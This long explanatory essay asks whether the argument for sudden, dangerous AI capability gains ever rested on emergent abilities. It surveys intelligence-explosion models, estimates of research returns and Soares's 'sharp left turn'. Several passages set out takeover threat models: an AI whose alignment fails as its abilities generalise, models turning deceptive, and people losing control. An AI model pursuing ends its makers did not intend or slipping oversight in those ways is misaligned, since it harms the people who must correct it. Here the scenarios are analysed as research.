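# Did the idea of sudden, dangerous AI capability gains ever depend on emergent abilities?

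## What is being claimed, and what it means for a claim to depend on evidence

A sudden capability gain occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) goes from modest to dangerous ability too quickly for people to respond. Writers have argued since the 1960s that this might happen. In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere described "emergent abilities" in large language models, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. On certain tests, small models scored near the level of guessing and scores rose steeply in large ones. Many readers took these steep curves as a sign that the older worry had been right. A year later three Stanford computer scientists argued that most of the steepness came from all-or-nothing scoring, and some readers then concluded that the worry no longer had support. Whether they were right depends on what the idea of sudden gains was originally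 based on.

The critics themselves connected emergent abilities to danger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these abilities matter for safety because they suggest that larger models might one day acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. Ten days later, an article from their university's AI institute, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps put the fear of unpredictable and malevolent large models "to bed". The article added that nobody need worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The following year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng drew on the same paper in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*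 to argue that harmful uses of AI will grow gradually and that people who keep testing their systems will have "plenty of time" to spot trouble.

Ng's argument goes from a curve plotted against model size to a conclusion about an amount of calendar time. It may be right, but it needs a further premise about how growth in model size translates into time. This premise is easy to miss because people use "sudden" to mean several different things.

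### Four things "sudden" can mean

A gain can be sudden because it breaks with the past trend. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, calls this a discontinuity in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It defines the term as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past, and measures its size by how many years the old pace would have needed to produce the same improvement. Its AI example is a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. That jump endangered nobody, and it led to nothing different in kind because chess programs had already beaten the world champion a decade before. A programmer who had watched private test games could also have predicted it.

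Whether a change counts as discontinuous can depend on which trend it is compared with. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay, gives the example of world economic output, which roughly fits a single accelerating curve over ten thousand years. The industrial revolution was in line with that curve, but it was a sharp break from the slow growth of the millennia before it.

Growth can also be fast without any break. Suppose AI systems help to design their successors, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. In a simple model of this, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of the current level, dy/dt = y², with the solution y = 1/(T − t), where T is a fixed future date. If T is sixteen years away, the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one. The curve is smooth before T and could be forecast by anyone who had fitted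 it correctly, yet nearly all the growth comes at the end. A real process would run into some limit before reaching infinity. AI Impacts says that a feedback loop in AI research "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it could look much like one to the people living through it.

Continuous growth is not necessarily slower. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that if AI speeds up research well before it reaches human level, it reaches human level earlier than it would under steady progress followed by a jump, assuming the research is equally hard in both cases. Another essay makes this point in its title, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

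A capability that grows steadily can still become dangerous suddenly if it crosses a threshold. Each piece of fissile material added to a pile may be the same as the last, but past the critical mass the chain reaction sustains itself. Similarly, an AI system might get steadily better at finding flaws in software until it is more skilled than the people who defend a power grid. It could then break in where it could not before, even if its progress had taken twenty years and everyone had predicted it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has this sort of threshold in mind in *A central AI alignment problem*, the post that introduced the phrase "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI will at some point begin to work well far outside the conditions of its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its alignment (its pursuit of what its makers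 intended) fails to carry over. He adds in a note that he means "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack, rather than AI that rewrites itself. He also expects the change to come quickly, but that is a separate prediction.

Last, a gain can be sudden merely in the sense that people did not expect it. The program AlphaGo surprised the public when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although, as Ng notes, Go programs had been improving gradually for many years. Whether a gain is surprising depends on who is watching and what information they have. A company that improves its systems smoothly but keeps the results secret could surprise everyone outside the company. Conversely, a company about to spend a hundred times as much on its next model might correctly forecast a jump that breaks every published trend.

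Each of these is dangerous if it leaves too little time to respond. A large discontinuity in a dangerous ability leaves very little time. Fast continuous growth may leave more, since weaker systems come first and have visible effects, but a warning helps only if there is time to act on it. A threshold could leave decades or no time at all. So evidence against one sense of "sudden" may have no bearing on another, and someone who says only that AI progress is gradual has denied just one of the four senses.

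### Jumps across model size and jumps over time

Emergent abilities are a finding about scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models. BIG-Bench, the source of many emergence results, is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. A scaling law is a smooth empirical relation between a model's prediction error and its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a simple form, L(N) = (N/c)^α, where L is the error, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about 21 percent, whatever the model's starting size.

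The third term is emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues split this into sharpness and unpredictability, which resemble two of the senses above, discontinuity and surprise. But Wei and colleagues plot each model as a separate point, with its score against the number of arithmetic operations used in training or the number of parameters, rather than against time.

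In their arithmetic example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication problems across several factors of ten in training computation. Scores then rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. This jump is a difference between models of different sizes that were available at the same time, rather than between models released one after another in order of size. Schaeffer and colleagues record that in March 2023 OpenAI was offering the public four of them, from 350 million parameters to 175 billion. A customer could have seen a small model get a sum wrong and a large one get it right on the same afternoon.

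Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and arguments about it concern how long that takes. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he said he expected AI powerful enough for something like 50 percent economic growth to precede AI powerful enough for 100 percent, probably by years rather than months or decades. A curve of scores against parameters cannot by itself confirm or refute that expectation.

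How quickly an ability improves over time depends partly on how quickly developers scale up their models. If an ability goes from guesswork to reliability between 10²² and 10²³ training operations, and the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, the change takes two years. If one developer makes its next training run a hundred times larger, the whole change can happen between one release and the next. This is also true of an ability that improves smoothly with size, so a smooth curve does not guarantee a long warning. Factors other than size also change over time. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which models with 137 and 175 billion parameters perform near chance, while a later model, PaLM, does better than chance with 62 billion. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons, and they warn that the scale at which an ability first appears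 is not fixed.

The two kinds of jump are still connected, because developers have built larger models year after year. Somebody who sees scores jump between one model size and the next therefore has some reason to expect a jump between this year's largest model and next year's. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that the largest models will keep getting larger each year, and they might not.

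The definition by size is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly when model size or computing power crosses a threshold, though it notes that researchers contest the suddenness. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scoring removes some of the jumps but not others. Popular accounts have been less careful about which kind of jump they mean. Stanford HAI's article says that emergent properties "are sometimes called 'sharp left turns'", which equates a bend in a graph of test scores with Soares's prediction about what a future AI will be able to do to the world.

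### Three ways a claim can depend on evidence

Whether the idea of sudden gains "depended" on emergent abilities is at least three questions, which can have different answers: where the idea came from, what justifies it, and what persuaded the people who came to believe it.

Where the idea came from is a matter of history, and the dates go a long way:

- 1965: the statistician I. J. Good publishes his paper on the "intelligence explosion".
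- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debate the speed of takeoff.
- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2018: Christiano publishes *Takeoff speeds*.
- June 2022: the emergence study by Wei and colleagues and Soares's post on the sharp left turn both appear.
- April 2023: Schaeffer and colleagues publish their critique.

The idea of sudden, dangerous AI capability gains was in print in 1965, so it did not come from a 2022 benchmark result. It could still have come to depend on one, because people often keep a conclusion and change their reasons for it. In 1998 Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that would improve itself. In 2017 he wrote that he would now talk about a more general question, how an AI's power grows with added resources, and that self-improvement was only one input to it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*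 quotes this remark in answering a charge by the philosopher William MacAskill, who had observed that many prominent people no longer pressed Bostrom's arguments, though they still thought AI uniquely dangerous. The essay replies that the basic assumptions had mostly survived and that only confidence in a discontinuity had fallen. Both the charge and the reply predate the emergence study, so the reasons were already shifting before anyone could have added emergent abilities to them.

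A claim's justification depends on a piece of evidence to the extent that the current argument for the claim would be weaker without it. Someone might give a sudden gain a 30 percent chance because humans outstripped other apes so quickly, then raise that to 40 percent on seeing the emergence curves. If the curves prove to be an artefact of scoring, that person should go back to about 30. Philosophers would call this discovery undercutting evidence, because it removes a reason for the belief. Going well below 30 would take rebutting evidence, which is a reason to think the belief false. Someone who had no view until the curves appeared should lower their estimate by much more, because they formed it from the curves.

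There is little evidence about what persuaded people. In Vice's *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers* (2023), the three critics describe "the mental picture a lot of people have": small models cannot do a task at all, and above some critical size they can do it very well. They say this picture easily leads to the fear that a developer will train a trustworthy model, then a bigger one, and find the bigger one deceptive or malicious. This is the critics' impression of their audience, not a survey, but it is believable, because a graph with a sharp bend is much quicker to grasp than Bostrom's book. Anyone convinced by the graph alone lost that reason for concern in April 2023 and would have had to read the older arguments to find out whether there were others.

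## The argument from AI that improves AI

The oldest argument for sudden gains is based on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at intellectual work can help build a better AI, which can then do the research better still. Whether this loop produces rapid gains depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The argument before language models

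I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in a single paragraph in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes it in full. Good imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The paragraph contains no data. Its conclusion follows only if improvements stay easy enough to find. After making one improvement, a machine might find the next ten times harder.

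*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether AI that improves AI would lead to sudden capability gains. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it is far enough ahead to take over the world. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years and in 1968 showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at making tools. After the demonstration, he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

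Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work and how much past wins help it win again. A better mouse does little for the mind of the person who designs the next mouse, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the designer itself.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky treats this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much extra capacity for work an AI gets back from the work it puts into improving itself. He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow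 only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late. With a k of 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he intends no analogy between uranium and minds, but his example shows that a tiny difference in a rate of return can determine whether people have time to shut a process down.

Yudkowsky then sketches three possibilities for AI. Returns might be poor, because many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests an amount of work w would then get back something like log(w), and reinvesting that would add almost nothing. Alternatively, an AI might get back slightly more than it invests, as the world economy seems to, and so gradually raise the rate of economic growth. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but adds that Hanson had not confirmed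 it. The third possibility, which Yudkowsky expects, is an intelligence explosion, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, whereas humans have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms.

Nick Bostrom made the most detailed version of the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, goes through Bostrom's reasons one at a time and rejects them all. By date, the evidence that these writers offered was:

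- Good, 1965: a definition, and a deduction from it.
- Yudkowsky, 2008: the rise of human brains, as a case in which one competitor's advantages did build on themselves.
- Yudkowsky, 2013: the evolution of human ancestors, the growth of the world economy, the record of chess programs, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.
- Bostrom, 2014: Moore's law combined with software advances, and several ways in which the first human-level AI might prove easy to improve, such as faster hardware, a larger library to learn from or a single clever insight about software.

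None of this could have come from tests of large language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Chess ratings are a kind of test result, but they compare programs from successive years, not language models of different sizes.

### Bostrom's relation, step by step

Bostrom's optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, meaning the amount of that effort that one more unit of intelligence costs. So:

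rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

If human engineers put in a constant effort and recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If the AI does the engineering instead, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, then the rate of improvement is also proportional to its intelligence. Growth is then exponential, with a fixed doubling time, but it can still be slow. As Thorstad points out, a thousandfold gain at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years.

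Bostrom's explosion requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, and he assumes it equals 1/I. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, so the rate becomes proportional to I², which gives the runaway curve y = 1/(T − t) described earlier.

He bases the 1/I on the history of computing. Suppose that human effort stays roughly constant while a system's capacity doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce this exponential growth, the effort needed for each unit of progress must fall as 1/I. If the AI then starts to contribute, at first as much as the humans and afterwards in proportion to I, the equation is dI/dt = a(1 + I)I, where I starts at 1 and a is (ln 2)/18 per month. This reproduces the figures that Thorstad reports from the book. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and goes to infinity at month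 18.

But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Thorstad cites a review by economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept the doublings going by using vastly more labour and capital. It is also doubtful that intelligence doubled each time the number of transistors did. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to the number Bostrom put into his relation, but it doesn't refute the relation itself or settle how recalcitrance changes as AI improves.

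### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Recent work approaches that question through a quantity called r, the returns to research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define it as the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the programs around a model. They assume the stock of chips stays fixed, since new factories take years to build, and call a runaway loop under that condition a software intelligence explosion.

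By the definition of r, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double software quality once, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If the AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month, then each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 1.25, each doubling needs about 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes only 0.87 times as long. With r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months, which is about how quickly Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was already doubling in efficiency.

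| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 months | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 12 | 28.5 | 148 months |

On logarithmic axes, software quality plotted against total research is a straight line with slope r, without any jumps. A tester who ran the same benchmark every month could see a smooth climb that kept getting steeper. Eth and Davidson say their analysis does not depend on discontinuous jumps in capability, because it assumes only ordinary improvements that feed back into themselves.

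Taken literally, the r = 1.25 row would reach infinity after about 46 months. Nobody expects that, since r must fall as software approaches the physical limits of a fixed set of chips. Change could still be fast with an r below 1. The first doubling after full automation might take one month, because so many AI researchers would be at work. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Progress would be slowing throughout, but people would still have little time to respond to a very large change.

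### Hanson, AI Impacts and Thorstad against the loop

Hanson concluded from Engelbart's failure that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competitors, especially when they share standards. He thought this was why farming and industry left less of a gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions had. He told Yudkowsky that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

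Modern AI research gives him some support. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) note that language models commonly use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on computer vision, and that academic research often inspires OpenAI's. But AI companies use new systems internally before anyone else has them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing it.

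Hanson's point is a stronger argument against one project taking over than against rapid progress. If every laboratory shares in the gains, no single one pulls ahead, but the whole field can still accelerate. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson himself predicted that an economy with human-level AI would double every one to twelve months.

AI Impacts objects that positive feedback loops are common but rarely move fast enough, or go far enough, to dominate anything. For example, better computers help engineers design better computers, but this has not led to runaway progress. The existence of a loop is therefore little reason, by itself, to expect a large effect. One reply, from Chan and colleagues, is that people still did most of the work in earlier loops, while AI would take over a growing share of it in this one. That explains why this loop might be unusual, but it doesn't establish that r is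 above 1.

Thorstad has the longest list of objections. One is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Another is that rapid growth tends to stop. A 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad accepts that AI research may have had high returns at some moments, but an intelligence explosion would require returns to stay high while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

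The formula for r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, as the r = 1.25 case shows, so the outcome depends on how steeply returns diminish. Thorstad is right that an estimate of r today is a poor guide to its value after ten doublings. Eth and Davidson reply that there is no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human level, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. This is a reason to think AI could go well beyond human level, but it does not show how hard that would be.

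He also points to bottlenecks: if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. And he cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Advocates of the r model can partly avoid this second point because they measure research output instead of intelligence, and twice as many AI researchers may do twice the research without being any smarter. But they have to assume that more researchers can substitute for better ones. Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have had much impact on the world.

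In a footnote, Thorstad asks whether emergent abilities could rescue the argument. He accepts that emergence is real and that a series of sharp leaps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but says that somebody still has to turn this possibility into an argument, and that it may add little to the existing case. So even this critic, writing after the emergence study, treats emergent abilities as a possible addition to the case for an intelligence explosion, and he attacks that case on other grounds.

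### What the current estimates rest on

AI Impacts said it would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth. Several groups have built such models since 2025, partly because the loop is no longer hypothetical. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. They judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close.

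Estimates of r compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both are hard to measure, so researchers use stand-ins.

| Source | What improved | Stand-in for research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms of all kinds | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | about 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
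| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | about 0.96 |

The first row comes from dividing 28 percent yearly improvement by 7 percent yearly growth in the workforce, and Eth and Davidson advise readers to be especially cautious about it. Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, while figures from one company leave out the academic research it builds on. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for language models and had to assume that progress was constant. They think researchers can learn little more from existing data and should now run experiments, such as randomly assigning teams different computing budgets and comparing how much they invent.

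Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied using paper counts, and find that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. If the central estimates held and nothing else got in the way, progress that started with a doubling time of 4.5 months would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

The most serious doubt concerns computing power. Researchers need it to run experiments, and all the historical estimates come from years when the supply was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output, holding it fixed divides each of their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction, which lowers their best guess for r from a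 range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

How much a shortage of chips would slow software progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a standard economic formula in which research effort and computing power are each less useful without the other. On one common setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The explosion would stop at that limit, but a year's progress at the normal pace would then take about twelve days.

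Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off between researchers and computing power directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline analysis, the two substitute for each other easily, which would allow AI to keep improving AI. If progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, however, computing power may remain a bottleneck. Whether such experiments are needed depends on how well small ones can predict what will work in large systems. They can do so to some extent. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

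Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. A large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson think developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, so they think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it. Even if each cycle kept taking three months, growth could be extremely fast. If four successive cycles multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain after a year would be about a thousandfold, though still finite. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably".

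In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers, so the figures are best read as the beliefs of two informed people. One reader complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses from five laboratory employees.

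The newest estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), addresses the problem that the usual models let the number of researchers substitute for their quality. In those models, some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires two things to improve fast enough. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit progress. Each chip must also yield more research on the tasks AI can do, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more work. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1.

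The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli also drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1. The paper stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are based on scattered and mostly historical evidence. The biggest unknown is how quickly efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the doubts about those requirements fully apply to it.

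This argument also uses language-model tests, but in a different role than in the emergence study. Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen. The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled humans. The length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Both trends are steady. If the capability trend turned out to be only half as fast, the central estimate for capability would fall from 3.45 to about 1.7, still above the threshold.

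Emergence appears only briefly in this literature. Eth and Davidson list the study by Wei and colleagues among their references and remark that more computing power can bring new capabilities as well as better scores on old tasks. They guess that counting such capability gains might double their estimate of r. That guess depends on larger systems being able to do more than smaller ones, and it would be the same if every new ability arrived gradually.

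## The argument from human evolution and general intelligence

The second long-standing argument compares AI progress with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have learned to light fires and land on the Moon. If a small biological difference had such large results, a small improvement to an AI system might too, even if the AI does not improve itself.

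### A small change in the brain

Much of the physical difference between human brains and other animals' brains is in size. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compares the cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, across species. Flattened out, a human's cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that the two brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no extra engineering module to explain the Moon landings. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but a huge gap in achievement opened up quickly by evolutionary standards. They infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that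 AI can probably cross one as well.

Brain size cannot be the whole explanation, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. The Scientific American article also treats a purely quantitative account as incomplete. Its author thinks human intelligence came mainly from refining some specialization, such as the one for language. He suggests the leap may have been the burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago, when people who had looked like us for 150,000 years began to behave in modern ways.

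Those dates make it harder to argue for a sudden gain. A change that is quick for evolution can be very slow for people, and humans took roughly 50,000 years after that burst of creativity to build an aeroplane. AI would presumably be faster, because it does not have to invent language or science first. But this advantage weakens the comparison with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, even if they did for humans, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

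### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares made the comparison with human evolution central to his post on the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI starts to work well far outside its training while its alignment fails to carry over. He thinks such an AI could threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without any training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting them for rocket engineering.

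Soares's reason for expecting alignment to fail at that moment also comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and a liking for sex rather than a wish to spread genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept seeking these pleasures but invented condoms to prevent pregnancy. He thinks an AI that behaves well in training could similarly stop doing what its makers want once it has options it never had in training.

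He explains the difference between abilities and alignment with the idea of an "attractor well", a low point that things tend to slide into from many directions. Systems can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many kinds of training, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum. So a system that developers keep pushing towards competence will tend to become generally competent. But it could use that competence for many different ends, and no comparable force pulls it towards human preferences.

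An attractor is a state that a process is likely to end up in, whether quickly or slowly. Soares relies on the human precedent for his claim about speed. He notes that humans with machines sharply outperform other animals on established measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists the usual replies: natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and culture may account for human capabilities. He does not pursue them, saying he is "flatly summarizing" his position instead of arguing for it.

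Soares treats recursive self-improvement as only one way an AI could take a sharp left turn, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. He cites no research on emergent abilities and no graph of test scores against model size. He mentions language models only in his notes, where he says their skill at answering moral questions isn't much evidence about how hard alignment will be.

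In a follow-up post the next month, Soares wrote that many of the decisive gains may come from something other than gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. He compared this to the way humanity's technical knowledge accumulated in culture and textbooks instead of genes. He contrasted systems that take a sharp left turn with systems that "ground along today's scaling curves" until they became equally capable. A bend in one of those curves would therefore have been a poor example of what he was predicting, and showing that the bend was an artefact does not undermine his argument.

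### Whether the change has to be abrupt

Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will carry over to many fields outside its training, and that the methods that kept earlier systems aligned will stop working when this happens. He also predicts that people will fail to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they cannot fix the problem.

None of these requires the change to happen overnight. It would be more dangerous if abilities in every field arrived together or in a single jump, but neither is necessary. Suppose an AI took five years to become competent outside its training. Its makers could watch the whole process and still lose control at the end, if they had spent those years on safety methods that worked only on weaker systems.

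People who do expect a jump often explain it by a bottleneck. Suppose an AI scientist needs four skills (planning, programming, knowledge of the field and long-term memory) and performs only as well as its weakest skill allows. If it scores 90 out of 100 on the first three and 20 on memory, it performs at 20. Its planning and programming may have been improving for years without improving its overall performance. If its memory then jumps to 90, so does its overall performance. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions long-term memory as one possible missing piece and says there could be a dozen others. Another candidate is situational awareness, an AI's understanding of what it is and how people train and use it, which would let it make better plans with skills it already had.

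Few-shot prompting is a helpful analogy here. A language model that fails at a task will sometimes succeed when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The examples do not change the model's parameters, so the model must be drawing on something it learned in training. Wei and colleagues used prompts of this kind in many of their tests, which is one connection between the evolutionary argument and the research on emergent abilities. But the analogy only illustrates how a small input can release an existing skill, and it is not evidence that a small input could release the ability to overpower people.

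AI Impacts replies to a related argument, that the first AI able to replace a human at some job must already be far better than humans at parts of it. People do not usually have to replace a worker all at once. They can work alongside a new technology and make up for what it lacks, though less efficiently. For example, someone can keep notes for an AI scientist with a poor memory, so its strength in planning will show up long before its memory improves. This makes it less likely that an AI's abilities would stay completely hidden until it could replace a worker. Some jump could still come when the AI stops needing help, since it would no longer have to wait for a person.

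What AI Impacts calls the "one algorithm" argument is that a jump might also come from a single discovery. A simple technology takes few steps to invent, so if it is also very valuable, each step should bring a great deal of progress. Some people suspect that intelligence is this simple, either because it evolved relatively quickly or because playing Go seems to use most of the mental moves that other intellectual work requires. Others suspect that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is the algorithm and just needs more hardware. If they are right, the discovery has already happened, and adding hardware would ordinarily bring gradual progress.

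AI Impacts considers the argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have remained rare. Its researchers had verified only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than about ten years of earlier progress, though they knew of several other likely cases. They would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than the known record suggests. The attractor well gives some support to the first condition but none to the second.

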